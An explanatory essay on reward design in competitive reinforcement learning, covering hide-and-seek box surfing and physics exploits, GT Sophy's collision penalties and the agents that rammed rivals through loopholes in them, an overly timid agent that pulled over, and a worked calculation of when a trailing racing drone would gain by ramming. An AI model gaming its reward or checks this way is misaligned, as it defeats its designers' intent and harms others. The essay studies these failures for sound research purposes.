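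The paper counts box surfing as one of six stages of strategy, but its closing discussion lists it among "unwanted behaviors", together with running away behind boxes and exploiting inaccuracies in the physics. It gives no explicit rule for telling a strategy from a bug. However, the researchers were looking for skills relevant to people, and Dharna and colleagues say that the designers wanted strategies a human might try without relying on flaws in the physics. On that basis, a trick counts as strategy if it would work in a real playground, as building forts and using ramps would but surfing would not. Children could also lock every box, though they would have no reason to if nobody could surf.

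The reward in hide-and-seek does little to separate legitimate strategies from exploits. Hiders can keep a ramp away from the seekers by locking it at the edge of the play area, which is the fourth stage of strategy, or by pushing it through the wall, which abuses the physics. They earn the same reward for staying hidden either way, so the second method counts as an exploit only because it doesn't fit the designers' idea of a real playground.

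A trick can pass this test and still seem unfair. In a variant of the game, seekers earned 3 points for each piece of food they collected, and hiders lost the same amount. Baker and colleagues hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used their head start to push the motionless seekers into a corner and trap them behind boxes. The researchers were surprised and called the strategy "extremely efficient and effective". The physics worked as intended, but children would probably call this a foul because the seekers never got to play.

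The researchers also varied a penalty for hiders that went too close to the walls, and the hiders learned the trick in every version. It took 35 billion training samples without the penalty, about 70 billion when the penalty applied only after the head start, and 140 billion when it applied throughout the game. In that last version, the hiders learned to stay near the centre and push the seekers away with a long box. A rule against moving the seekers during the head start would have addressed the cause.

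### Does competition expose bugs faster?

Hide-and-seek gives the idea some support. The seekers learned to surf only after the hiders had locked the ramps away, when simpler ways into the fort no longer worked. Baker and colleagues also trained agents in a similar environment without competition, rewarding them for reaching situations they had rarely encountered. These agents moved the boxes less when the reward took more detail into account, and agents that hardly move boxes are unlikely to discover surfing.

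However, that experiment measured movement rather than the number of bugs found, and agents have found many flaws without a learning opponent. The StarCraft agents, for example, fought a fixed script. Dharna and colleagues also describe an agent that David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained in 2018 inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom. The agent learned to move in ways that stopped the imitation monsters from firing, and it could make fireballs disappear as they began to form. This worked only because the network predicted the game wrongly in situations unlike its training data, so the policy would fail in the real game.

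It is also hard to argue that competition helps agents find bugs quickly, since surfing took 380 million games. None of these experiments compared how long agents needed to find the same bug with and without an opponent. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that a learning opponent affects which bugs are worth finding. For example, a seeker had little to gain from surfing while ramps still worked.

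Competition can also create new loopholes. In 2020 Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced PAIRED, a method in which one program designs tasks for two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist. The designing program and the antagonist both receive more reward when the antagonist outscores the protagonist. The aim is to produce tasks that are possible but that the protagonist has yet to master. The researchers tried this in a simulated robotics task, where the designing program applied physical forces to the agents. Dharna and colleagues report that the program appeared to tell the agents apart, pushing the protagonist harder and making the task easier for the antagonist. This widened the gap in scores without producing useful tasks. The researchers never fully established how the program distinguished between them.

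### Can an opponent close a loophole?

Without any change to the simulator, the hiders learned to counter box surfing by locking the boxes before they built a fort. This only partly worked, as their reward kept falling even after they discovered the defence. Baker and colleagues think this is probably because teams of one or two often lacked the time to lock every box. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three 36% more. Locking boxes also takes time the hiders could have spent on their fort, and seekers can still use the bug against any team that has not learned the defence.

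Other exploits leave the opponent with no good response. Seekers cannot move during the head start, so they can do little about hiders who run away forever behind a box, and the designers had to add a boundary. Seekers also cannot reach a ramp that has gone through the wall.

An opponent also needs a reason to respond. In hide-and-seek, whatever one team gains the other loses, apart from the penalty for leaving the play area, so a successful exploit always hurts the other team. The damage reward in StarCraft is not zero-sum. *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* describes a version of SMAC in which both armies learn, and each receives a positive or zero reward for the damage it deals, the units it kills and the battles it wins. The paper argues that a team must defeat every enemy unit to maximise this reward. That is not true when shields regenerate, as the falling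 win rate of MA-Trace shows. A team loses no points when the enemy shoots down its shields, so two learning teams could both gain by trading shield damage until time ran out. Either team would have a reason to stop trading and win outright only if the bonus for winning exceeded the damage reward it would give up.

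## Gran Turismo: teaching a racing agent not to ram

A wall around the play area stopped the hiders in hide-and-seek from running away, but a designer cannot remove ramming from a racing game so easily. Cars that race closely sometimes touch, and whether the contact is a foul depends on who caused it and how much harm it did. Sony AI faced this problem when it trained GT Sophy, an agent for the PlayStation racing simulator Gran Turismo Sport. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) describe how the agent learned to beat some of the world's best players under rules that are partly unwritten.

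In Gran Turismo competitions, human stewards review each incident and decide whether a driver deserves a penalty. If so, the game forces that driver's car to slow to 100 km/h in certain zones of the track. Stewards accept a small amount of accidental contact. Beyond that, the rules are ambiguous and the decision depends on context, including what the contact did to the cars involved. GT Sophy received a signal when its car touched another, but no indication of whether the contact deserved a penalty, so the researchers had to write their own penalties.

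These penalties also had to be immediate. GT Sophy acted ten times a second with a discount factor of 0.9896, which halves the value of a reward for every 6.6 seconds of delay. A penalty a minute after a collision would have kept about 0.2% of its weight in the return, too little to deter collisions.

### Eight rewards and penalties

The reward was a weighted sum of eight terms, none of which rewarded winning the race. The researchers tuned the weights by hand for each of three tracks: Dragon Trail Seaside, Lago Maggiore and the Circuit de la Sarthe.

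| Term | Amount at each step, before weighting | Shortcut or foul it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Course progress | Metres gained along the centre line, or 0 while off course | Cutting corners |
| Off-course penalty | −(time off course) × speed²; at Sarthe, −(time off course) × speed | Cutting corners |
| Wall penalty | −(time touching a wall) × speed² | Hitting walls or leaning on them |
| Tyre-slip penalty | −(slip ratio, at most 1) × (slip angle), summed over four tyres | None; sliding makes the car harder to control |
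| Passing bonus | Metres gained on each nearby rival, negative if lost | Following a rival instead of overtaking; letting rivals past |
| Any-collision penalty | −1 if the car is touching any rival | Pushing cars off the road |
| Rear-end penalty | −(difference in velocity)² for each car hit from behind | Bumping from behind |
| Unsporting-collision penalty | −1 for contact the agent probably caused | Blameworthy contact at Sarthe |

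The tyre-slip penalty applied only at Seaside and Maggiore, and the unsporting-collision penalty only at Sarthe, so each track used seven terms.

Three of the reward terms work together to discourage corner cutting. The game measures progress at the nearest point on the centre line, so a car that drives straight across a tight sequence of bends gains distance quickly. GT Sophy therefore earned no progress reward with three or more tyres out of bounds, and it received a penalty. The penalty scaled with the square of the car's speed, so a second off course at 200 km/h was penalised four times as heavily as one at 100 km/h. At Sarthe, where cars exceed 300 km/h, the squared penalty would have become very large, so the researchers used plain speed and doubled the penalty in the first and last chicanes. They also switched off the passing bonus there, which removed the reward for using a shortcut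 to overtake.

The off-course penalty did not make the agent slower. When the researchers removed it in solo laps at Maggiore, the share of laps within the track limits fell from 98% to 90%, and the average lap time rose from 114.47 to 115.07 seconds.

Wurman and colleagues say the wall penalty helps the agent learn to avoid walls. Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025) use a similar penalty specifically to stop their agent from changing direction quickly by bouncing off barriers, as they explain in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo 7*.

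With only the plain progress reward, the agent learned to follow the car in front if that car was fast enough, because it could progress at nearly the same rate without risking a collision. The passing bonus corrects this by rewarding every metre gained on a rival that is up to 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind, so a complete pass earns the bonus for 60 metres. Losing ground brings an equal penalty, which the researchers included so that an agent could not earn reward by repeatedly dropping back and passing again. Both the bonus and the penalty apply to any step that starts or ends within this range. If they applied only to steps that ended there, a car could drop out of range without a penalty and collect a small reward each time it came back.

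Discounting still favours early passes. If the agent gains 10 metres on a rival and loses them five seconds later, it keeps the equivalent of about 4 metres of reward, which is more than it would get from a permanent gain of the same size made nine seconds later. In races, GT Sophy took the first opportunity to pass on a straight, even when this left the rival enough room to pass it back. Discounting may partly explain this, though Wurman and colleagues describe the behaviour only as a weakness in strategy.

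### Why fault is hard to compute

When one car runs into the back of another, the following car appears to be at fault, but the car in front may have braked unusually early or swerved across its path. A rule for assigning fault has to account for what both drivers did beforehand and what each could reasonably have expected. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) reports that the researchers considered training a classifier to decide who was to blame, but did not have enough labelled collisions.

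The first agents that Sony AI tested against strong human players received a penalty for every collision, whoever caused it. They were sometimes too cautious, braking near other cars or giving way when a rival approached. To show the effect more clearly, the researchers trained an agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over to the side of the road, waited for the others to pass and then drove round alone.

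The researchers then tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent had caused. They wrote rules based on conversations with stewards and the few examples they had. With every version, the agent found a way to hit other cars without being penalised. Just over a week before GT Sophy's first public race, agents trained this way raced some of the best drivers at Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes Gran Turismo. The agents pushed cars out of their way and blocked aggressively when others tried to pass. The feedback was that the agents would be thrown out of the event for poor sportsmanship.

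Sony AI does not describe the loopholes, but GT Sophy's final penalties show how one could arise. The rear-end penalty applies only if the other car is in front. The unsporting-collision penalty covers rear-ending or sideswiping a rival on a straight, and any collision in a curve unless the rival ran into the agent from behind. An agent that cuts in front of a rival and brakes, so that the rival hits it from behind, incurs only the penalty that applies to any collision.

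An example with invented numbers shows why a designer might combine the two approaches. Suppose a pass is worth 20 points. If the agent tries to pass cleanly, there is a 30% chance of contact, and a third of those contacts are its own fault. If it shoves the rival aside, there is always contact, but the designer's fault rule detects the shove only 5% of the time. The rule is accurate for clean attempts, and either method gets the agent past.

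| Penalty | Expected cost of a clean attempt | Expected cost of a shove | Best choice for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for every contact | 30 | 100 | Stay behind |
| 100 when the rule finds the agent at fault | 10 | 5 | Shove |
| 20 for every contact, plus 100 when the rule finds the agent at fault | 16 | 25 | Attempt a clean pass |

In the first row, the agent stays behind because it is penalized for other drivers' mistakes. In the second, shoving scores better than racing cleanly because the rule usually misses the shove. In the third, the small flat penalty means shoving is no longer worthwhile, but a clean attempt still is. A single flat penalty of 50 would also work here, but it would penalize a light brush as heavily as a high-speed crash.

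GT Sophy's final reward followed the pattern in the third row. It included a small penalty for any contact and larger ones for rear-ending another car and, at Sarthe, for other contact that was probably the agent's fault. Simply raising the penalty for any collision at Sarthe had made the agent very timid.

The chance of contact matters as much as the size of the penalty. If that chance fell from 30% to 10%, an attempt to pass cleanly would lose the agent only 10 points on average, even under the first rule, and it would try to pass. Sony AI gives a similar explanation for why the penalty for any collision no longer made the agent timid by the time of the races. Larger networks, better training and a clearer representation of nearby cars had made it safer when driving close to others, and it had practised against better opponents.

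Wurman and colleagues tested the collision penalties by removing them. Teams of four agents raced four copies of the October 2021 version of GT Sophy in ten seven-lap races at Sarthe. The researchers counted "questionable collisions", a rough indication of possible penalties. The agents became notably more aggressive as the researchers removed penalties, and test drivers and stewards judged every version with fewer penalties to be much too unsportsmanlike. This experiment measured only the aggressive side of the trade-off. The evidence for timidity comes from the researchers' accounts of their early tests and from the agent that pulled over.

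None of the eight reward terms penalises blocking without contact. The passing bonus encourages it, since the agent loses reward whenever a nearby rival gains ground. Encouraging some blocking is reasonable because defending a position is part of racing, but the reward could discourage excessive blocking only when it led to a collision.

### Choosing the opponents

Self-play did not prepare GT Sophy for human drivers. A person entering a difficult corner may brake a fraction of a second earlier than the agent would, and an agent that has raced only copies of itself is likely to be following too closely to avoid a collision. The stewards would then penalise the agent for hitting the other car from behind. Wurman and colleagues point out that in zero-sum games such as chess and Go, one player's poor move does not cause the other to be penalised.

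The researchers therefore trained GT Sophy against a mixture of agents from earlier experiments and the relatively slow cars that the game controls. They chose the earlier agents by hand, preferring well-behaved ones. To test this choice, they trained five agents from scratch against each of three groups of opponents and raced them in teams of four against the October version of GT Sophy.

The same collision penalties can produce a reckless agent or a timid one, depending on its training opponents. Agents trained against the usual mixture of opponents scored the most points and caused the fewest questionable collisions. Agents trained only against the game's own cars had middling scores and caused many collisions. Sony AI attributes this to a lack of variety, since the agents did not learn from the game's cars how to drive around anyone else. Agents trained against accident-prone opponents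 kept away from other cars and were not very competitive, which Sony AI compares to "learned helplessness". In the invented example, an aggressive rival keeps the chance of contact high however carefully the agent drives, so staying behind remains the best choice.

The agent also needed varied practice at overtaking. A car can pass on a long straight by first driving in the slipstream of the car ahead, where there is less air resistance, but the opportunity may not arise in an entire race. If the rival always drives on the right in these situations, the agent learns to pass only on the left, and a human driver can block it by moving left. The researchers, advised by a retired competitive driver, chose a few important situations on each track and had the agent practise many variations of them. In the slipstream exercises, simple controllers steered the opponents along chosen lines so that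 the agent met rivals on both sides. The agent also practised with zero to seven cars nearby, starting from random places on the track.

GT Sophy had no opportunity to learn one unfair tactic, attacking from an opponent's blind spot, because all of its training opponents could see in every direction. GT Sophy itself perceives the cars behind it as clearly as those in front. Human players have to use mirrors or change their view to see behind them, so an agent that trained against people might have learned to exploit this.

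### The races of July and October 2021

In the week after the failed test, Sony AI adopted the combined collision penalties, trained new agents and tested them to find the best behaved. The public event took place on 2 July 2021 at Polyphony Digital's headquarters. GT Sophy first won three solo time trials against leading drivers, by 1.5 seconds at Seaside, 0.2 at Maggiore and 1.8 at Sarthe. Four copies then raced as a team against four of the best Japanese players. Drivers earned 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points from first place to last, and the final race, at Sarthe, counted double.

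The human team won by 86 points to 70, even though GT Sophy took first place in two of the three races. In a rematch on 21 October with the same tracks, cars and drivers, GT Sophy won by 104 to 52 and took the top two places in every race.

| | July 2021 | October 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Points for GT Sophy | 70 | 104 |
| Points for the human team | 86 | 52 |
| Stewards' decisions against GT Sophy | Two collision penalties and one warning | Two penalties for excessive contact at Sarthe |
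| Stewards' decisions against the human team | One collision penalty | One penalty and two warnings at Sarthe |

Between the two events, the researchers enlarged the neural network, improved the training and the mix of opponents, and made small changes to the reward and to the information the agent received. The stewards gave GT Sophy two collision penalties in July and two in October at Sarthe, the race with the most incidents. These numbers are very small, but they are consistent with the agent becoming faster and more skilled while its conduct stayed about the same. Its conduct was close to the human standard in both events, though slightly worse on collision penalties. After the July event, Takuma Miyazono, one of the four human drivers, said he had felt "a kind of friendly rivalry" with the agent.

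Both teams also received several smaller penalties at Sarthe for leaving the track, especially in the final chicane. The researchers had doubled the off-course penalty and removed the passing bonus in two places, including this chicane, but these changes did not stop every shortcut.

The start at Sarthe was particularly difficult because eight cars accelerate from a standstill and reach a chicane almost together. Eight copies of GT Sophy might get through fairly smoothly, but with human drivers there was always some bumping. The researchers tried many versions of the reward to find an agent that test drivers would accept at the start and that did not lose too many places. In October they used two policies, a specialist for the first 2,100 metres and a slightly more competitive one for the rest of the race. Even so, the GT Sophy car that started first collided with a human driver in the first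 chicane, slid off the track and fell to last, but it recovered to win the race. In an informal rematch immediately afterwards, the researchers used the starting policy for the whole distance, with similar results.

Careful policy selection, as well as the reward, kept GT Sophy's driving acceptable. An agent's behaviour continues to vary during training even after its average performance has stopped improving, so the researchers saved thousands of policies and filtered them by lap time, collisions and time off course. A committee then reviewed scores, plots and videos of the remaining candidates and raced the best ones against each other. The finalists raced test drivers, whose opinions counted in the final choice. People could therefore judge the agent's conduct directly, which compensated for some of what the reward could not express.

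### Later Gran Turismo agents

GT Sophy has since become a permanent part of Gran Turismo 7. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) traces its development from a limited release in February 2023, through version 2.0 that November, with more than 340 cars, to version 3.0 in December 2025. It describes version 2.1, from March 2025, as more sportsmanlike, but gives no collision figures for comparison with the 2021 agent.

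More detailed evidence comes from the agent that Lee and colleagues trained for Gran Turismo 7. The original GT Sophy received the exact positions and speeds of nearby cars, which would be hard to obtain on a real track. The newer agent uses a small forward-facing camera image and measurements of its own car's motion. It builds on *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (Vasco, Seno and colleagues, 2024), whose agent beat the best human drivers using similar inputs but drove alone on the track.

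The newer agent's reward penalizes any contact, regardless of fault. It combines a fixed penalty with a second one equal to the squared difference in speed between the two cars. The published weights are 3 for the passing bonus and 6 for the fixed penalty, so a complete 60-metre pass earns 180 points before discounting. If the fixed penalty applies ten times a second, as it did for GT Sophy, three seconds of contact would cancel that bonus. An agent could therefore gain by leaning on a rival at nearly equal speed for up to three seconds if this were the only way past. Hitting the rival hard would bring a much larger penalty.

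In tests, the agent started last of 20 cars in four-lap races against 19 game-controlled cars. On all three tracks, it generally finished further ahead of them than a human champion did. Lee and colleagues measured sportsmanship by total contact time and rejected any version of the agent with more contact than the champion's worst result. At Sarthe, the chosen agent still spent more time touching other cars than the champion typically did. The researchers attribute this to the unpredictable first corner, where most collisions happen. A version of GT Sophy trained for comparison had less contact there, probably because it knew exactly where the other cars were.

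These results don't show how the agent would behave around people. It trained only against the game's own cars, though with varied engine power and weight, and was tested against the same kind of opponent. In the 2021 experiments, agents trained in a similar way became too aggressive against unfamiliar rivals. Lee and colleagues leave races against top human drivers to future work. Their measure of sportsmanship also adds up contact regardless of who caused it, the same limitation that made the early penalties fail.

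By late 2025, four years after GT Sophy's first races, its reward again took fault into account. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) lists the terms then in use. One tries to determine who caused a collision and, if it was the agent, penalizes it by the squared difference in velocity. Sony AI still paired this with a second penalty for any contact, regardless of fault.

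Ma and colleagues also tested whether a language model could write such a reward from a single instruction, to win races while obeying the rules and "maintaining good sportsmanship". In each of four rounds, the model wrote ten reward functions, and the researchers trained agents on five of them. A second model compared the agents' driving and picked the best. A person then commented on it, and the first model used the comments to revise the reward. The researchers repeated the whole procedure ten times.

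The researchers set limits on contact and on time off the track, based on the worst of five GT Sophy agents, and treated any agent that exceeded them as finishing last. They needed the limit on time off the track because some agents had gained an advantage by taking illegal shortcuts. All ten of the final agents stayed within the limits, and three finished higher on average than GT Sophy. When a language model's comments replaced the person's, only three of the ten stayed within the limits. All 200 reward functions the researchers analysed included some penalty or reward meant to prevent collisions, so the model did not need a person to tell it that collisions were bad. Human comments seem to have helped more with balancing the rewards and penalties.

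Ten people who knew the game watched pairs of agents and chose the one that better followed the instruction. They agreed with one another about 79% of the time, and the choices of the model that compared the agents matched theirs about 74% of the time. The instruction covered winning as well as conduct, so these figures do not measure disagreement about sportsmanship alone. But they suggest that even a model that matched human judgement perfectly would sometimes choose a different agent than a particular driver or steward would.

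## Two-drone races: what agents do when winning is what pays

Sony AI trained GT Sophy to win races without rewarding it for winning. Researchers have mostly trained racing drones the same way, usually with no rival on the course. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) instead trained two drones against each other and rewarded them mainly for being in front. The drones learned to fly faster against a live rival, to take fewer risks once the rival had crashed, and apparently to block. But the reward included no penalty for causing a rival's crash, so a drone could in principle have gained by fouling.

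### Racing against the clock

In drone racing, pilots steer small four-rotor aircraft through a series of gates using video from an onboard camera. In 2022 Swift, from the University of Zurich, became the first autonomous drone to beat champion-level pilots in head-to-head races, and its designers described it in *Nature* the following year. According to The Decoder, Swift was rewarded for moving towards the centre of the next gate while keeping it in view. Swift reached about 22 metres per second on an indoor track. Its designers trained part of its perception with motion capture, which uses fixed cameras to measure a drone's exact position.

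MonoRace, from Delft University of Technology, won a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 without motion capture, using one forward-facing camera and a motion sensor, and beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. Popular Science's *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* contrasts this with Swift's victory in a controlled laboratory setting. The drones flew twice through 11 gates in a large hall, and MonoRace's best time was 16.56 seconds, with a top speed of just over 100 km/h. The study appeared in *Science Robotics* in October 2026, according to Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*.

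*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the study, gives the full reward function, which has eight terms. The designers weighted these terms differently from one network to the next.

| Term | Amount at each step, before weighting | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Metres gained towards the centre of the next gate, up to a cap | Getting round the course |
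| Gate bonus | 1 for passing a gate | Getting round the course |
| Offset penalty | −(distance from the gate's centre), charged on passing it | Staying clear of the frame |
| Rotation penalty | −(rate of rotation)² | Smooth flight |
| Camera penalty | −(angle between the camera and the next gate), if above 60° | Keeping the gate in view |
| Motor-change penalty | −(change in each motor command beyond a threshold) | Sparing the motors |
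| Low-command penalty | −(amount by which each motor command falls below 0.5) | Sparing the motors |
| Crash penalty | −1 for a collision | Staying in the air |

The motor-change penalty closed a small loophole. An early policy switched the motors almost exclusively between their lowest and highest settings, and the real motors overheated. The simulator did not model temperature, so training did not penalise this way of flying. The designers first tried the low-command penalty, which only one of the competition networks used, then found that penalising large changes worked better.

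The cap on progress reward made some networks slower and safer. For the two slowest networks, the designers set it at 10 metres per second, so a drone flying at 20 earned no more per second than one flying at 10. The cap applies to gains but not losses, so a drone still earns no net reward by flying back and forth.

The fastest network, M16, was a retrained version of M17. In this last round of training, it appears to have had no progress reward and a gate bonus of 30 instead of M17's 10. A policy that can already complete the course probably has less need for feedback at every step.

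None of the eight terms concerns a rival. The network's inputs describe only the drone's own motion and the next two gates, so MonoRace flew every head-to-head race as a time trial. The team decided how much risk to take against each opponent by choosing which network to fly. Its options included the slow M23, which completed 38 of 43 flights, and the faster M17, which completed five of seven. The team used M17 in the quarter-final and switched to the even faster M16 for the semi-final and final.

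The official results show no finishing time for the human pilot in any of these three races, and none for MonoRace in the final. A much slower flight would therefore have been enough to win the quarter-final and semi-final, although the human pilots may have crashed because they were trying to keep up. A policy that could see its rival might have slowed down once it was sure to win, but MonoRace had no such information.

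MonoRace's lack of information about rivals hurt it more in another event, where four autonomous drones flew at once. It took off first, caught up with slower drones that it had to lap, and flew into one of them, finishing third. It had no way of detecting the other drone, so the collision wasn't deliberate, though a spectator might have taken it for ramming.

### Paying for the lead

Pasumarti and colleagues gave each drone its rival's position and velocity. They trained two neural networks, one for each drone, at the same time in simulation, then transferred them without further training to real 32-gram drones. The reward has these parts.

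| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Passing a gate while leading | 10 |
| Passing a gate while behind | 5 |
| Completing a lap in the lead | 50 |
| Crashing out of the race | −2 |
| Any other contact | −0.1 per step |
| Commanding fast rotation | A penalty that grows with the square of the rate |

The formula printed for the last row has two minus signs that cancel, so it would reward a drone for spinning. Pasumarti and colleagues describe the term as minimising energy, so one of the minus signs is probably a misprint.

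The paper calls this a sparse reward for winning. It is sparse compared with a progress reward, but drones earn points at every gate, even when they are behind. On a lap with six gates, the leader earns 6 × 10 + 50 = 110 points and the follower earns 30, so 80 of the leader's points depend on being in front. The results therefore show what agents learn when a reward strongly favours leading, but not whether a single reward at the end of the race would have been enough.

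Even with a reward at every gate, the drones needed a lot of training. Project leader Antonio Loquercio says it used 10,240 simulated environments running in parallel, according to *Mastering the Art of the Game*, an article from NCSA, the supercomputing centre that supported the work. Training was less steady than for a single drone, and the lead in reward switched back and forth between the two networks. But all three training runs the researchers compared produced competitive policies.

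### Why progress rewards failed around obstacles

To separate the effect of the reward from the effect of having a rival, the researchers trained policies in four ways.

| Training | Reward |
|---|---|
| Alone, progress | Distance gained towards the next gate |
| Alone, sparse | The reward for gates and laps |
| With a rival, progress | Distance gained towards the next gate, plus distance gained on a nearby rival |
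| With a rival, sparse | The reward for gates and laps |

The third method resembles the passing bonus in Gran Turismo. It applied when the rival was up to 10 metres ahead or 5 metres behind.

The races took place on two small tracks, a figure of eight and a more complex circuit that included a dive from an upper gate through a lower one. Each track also had a version with obstacles, placed so that a drone had to move away from the next gate before it could reach it. The drones received no information about where the obstacles were, but they did receive their own position on the track, so they could learn from experience which places to avoid.

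The researchers first tested the policies trained alone, flying each one 50 times over three laps.

| Track | Progress reward: runs completed | Progress reward: lap time | Sparse reward: runs completed | Sparse reward: lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight | 100% | 4.76 s | 100% | 5.29 s |
| Figure of eight, obstacles | 0% | No laps completed | 98% | 5.72 s |
| Complex | 98% | 5.68 s | 94% | 6.42 s |
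| Complex, obstacles | 0% | No laps completed | 0% | 10.08 s, on the few laps completed |

The progress reward produced faster drones on open tracks, but drones trained with it could not complete a single lap when the track had obstacles. Pasumarti and colleagues explain that the reward discourages a drone from moving away from the gate, which it must do to get around an obstacle.

This explanation is right about training, but the detour is still the better policy under a progress reward. Suppose a drone is 3 metres from a gate with an obstacle in between, and has to back off to 4 metres before it can fly round. Backing off loses 1 point and the approach then earns 4, for a total of 3, because progress rewards add up to the net distance gained. Waiting at the obstacle earns nothing. If backing off takes 25 steps and the approach takes 50, the detour is still worth about 1.6 points with a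 discount factor of 0.99 per step. It also lets the drone reach the rest of the course.

An untrained policy that drifts towards the obstacle earns reward immediately. One that backs off loses reward immediately and recovers it only by completing the detour, which it rarely does early in training, so the learning algorithm strengthens the move towards the obstacle. Under the sparse reward, neither move earns anything by itself. The drone therefore has no incentive to press against the obstacle, and when it happens to get round, it collects the full reward for the gate.

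The progress policies failed in two ways. On the figure of eight with obstacles, the drone hit gates and obstacles 175 times in 50 runs. On the complex track, it hit no gates or obstacles but never completed a lap. It may have learned to stop short of the first obstacle, though hitting the ground or leaving the course would also fit these figures.

A designer could keep the progress reward but measure progress along a path around the obstacles, so the drone would earn reward for every metre of the detour. Pasumarti and colleagues acknowledge that planning a rough path in advance could work for fixed obstacles, but point out that it would fail for moving ones, which would include a rival drone.

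The sparse reward was not enough on its own. The drone trained on it without a rival also failed on the complex track with obstacles, while the one trained with a rival succeeded. Pasumarti and colleagues think competition helped by leading the drones to try a wider range of behaviours. The comparison slightly favours training with a rival, because the researchers kept only the better of the two drones that trained together. However, they did the same for the drones trained with a rival on a progress reward, and those still failed around obstacles.

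### The results of the races

The researchers raced the four kinds of policy against each other over three laps, with 50 simulated races for each pairing on each track. If both drones crashed out, the race was a draw. The policy trained with a rival on the sparse reward won 91.17% of its races, or 547 of 600 against three opponents on four tracks.

That average is partly due to how badly some opponents flew. On the tracks with obstacles, neither progress policy could handle the obstacles, and the sparse policy trained alone could handle them only on the figure-eight track. So in five of the twelve pairings, the opponent was unlikely to finish. Races on the open tracks were closer.

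| Opponent | Track | Races won by the sparse policy trained with a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, progress | Figure of eight | 100% |
| Alone, progress | Complex | 84% |
| Alone, sparse | Figure of eight | 62% |
| With a rival, progress | Figure of eight | 66% |

Beating the progress policy trained alone is the most informative of these results, since that policy was fast and reliable on open tracks. In the two matchups with lower win rates, Pasumarti and colleagues say that many of the races their drone failed to win involved an opponent flying into it or behaving erratically in ways it had not encountered in training, so those opponents were not necessarily better racers.

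The same weakness appeared in the real races, of which there were only three per pairing. On the figure-of-eight track, the drone trained with a rival on the sparse reward did better than the drone trained alone on a progress reward when the two met. But they had the same average win rate across all opponents, because the sparse-reward drone drew all three of its races against the drone trained with a rival on a progress reward. That opponent flew poorly outside the simulator and did badly against everyone, but its behaviour led the sparse-reward drone to crash twice while clearly ahead and once at the start, as both rushed for the central gate. In three further races on the complex track, the sparse-reward drone beat the drone trained alone twice, and the third race ended in a draw after a collision.

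Three races are too few to rank two policies confidently. A drone that wins only 37% of its races will still win three in a row about one time in twenty. The flight speeds somewhat better support the claim that competition helps a policy transfer to real drones. On the figure of eight, the real and simulated average speeds differed by 0.43 metres per second for the drone trained with a rival, compared with 0.76 for the one trained alone and rewarded for progress. The drone trained with a rival also crashed less often, and no other policy completed the real figure of eight with obstacles. Loquercio told NCSA that his team is still investigating why.

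None of this shows that the method would beat Swift or MonoRace. Pasumarti and colleagues report a top speed of 9.9 metres per second, about a third of MonoRace's, and their drones got their positions from 25 motion-capture cameras. The progress policies they raced against use a reward similar to the champion drones', but they fly much smaller aircraft and were trained differently.

### Speed, caution and blocking

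The reward has no term for speed or caution, but the drones learned when each was worthwhile. On the complex track, the researchers compared flights against a rival still in the race with flights after the rival had crashed.

| | Live rival | Crashed rival |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 5.9 m/s | 5.3 m/s |
| Highest speed | 9.9 m/s | 8.7 m/s |
| Speed at the last gate | 8.3 m/s | 5.4 m/s |

An example with invented numbers shows why the same reward can produce both behaviours. Suppose a fast lap has a 5% risk of crashing and, if the drone finishes, a 70% chance of leading throughout. A careful lap has a 1% risk of crashing and a 40% chance of leading. A drone that crashes gets no reward for the lap and receives the penalty of 2.

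| | Expected reward, live rival | Expected reward, crashed rival |
|---|---|---|
| Fast lap | 82 | 104 |
| Careful lap | 61 | 109 |

While the rival is still in the race, the extra risk is worth taking because it often secures the 80 points that depend on the lead. Once the rival is out of the race, the drone leads at any speed, and a crash is almost the only way to lose the reward. Discounting still gives it some reason to keep moving. MonoRace's team chose how much risk to take by picking a network before each race, whereas these drones could change how they flew mid-race.

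The blocking is harder to establish. In one real race, a drone with a slight lead took a wide line into a gate and forced its rival to the outside, where the rival hit the gate's frame. Pasumarti and colleagues call this a learned blocking manoeuvre and compare it with a safer line that a drone flew after its rival had crashed. Loquercio told NCSA that the drones learned "defensive blocking to push the opponent towards subpar racelines".

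The reward can make blocking worthwhile even if a drone has to fly a slower line to keep its rival behind. A drone that loses the lead just before the fourth of six gates and never regains it earns 65 points less on that lap: 5 for each of the three remaining gates and 50 for the lap.

But a drone may also run wide because it is flying too fast to turn more tightly, and the drones do fly faster against live rivals. The comparison with a crashed rival changes both the speed and the opponent, so it cannot show whether the leader runs wide because of its speed or to block. A better test would keep the speed the same and put the rival on different sides of the leader. If the leader moved to cover whichever side the rival was on, it would be blocking.

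### Does the reward invite fouling?

Pasumarti and colleagues do not report any deliberate ramming, and Loquercio says their drones often passed slower opponents without a collision. But the reward may give a trailing drone a reason to ram. On a six-gate lap, the leader earns 110 points and the follower 30, while a drone that crashes out loses only 2. The only penalty for causing a rival to crash is 0.1 points for each step of contact.

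A drone that crashes out loses more than the penalty of 2, because it also loses all the reward it would have earned in the rest of the race. The arithmetic below includes that lost reward. It assumes a race of three six-gate laps with no discounting, and ignores the small penalties for contact and control. It also assumes that ramming always puts the leader out of the race, and that the follower would otherwise stay behind until the finish.

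| When the follower rams | Reward if it stays behind | Reward if it rams and survives | Chance of survival needed for ramming to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the race | 90 | 330 | 28% |
| Last gate of the first lap | 65 | 280 | 24% |
| Last gate of the race | 5 | 60 | 11% |

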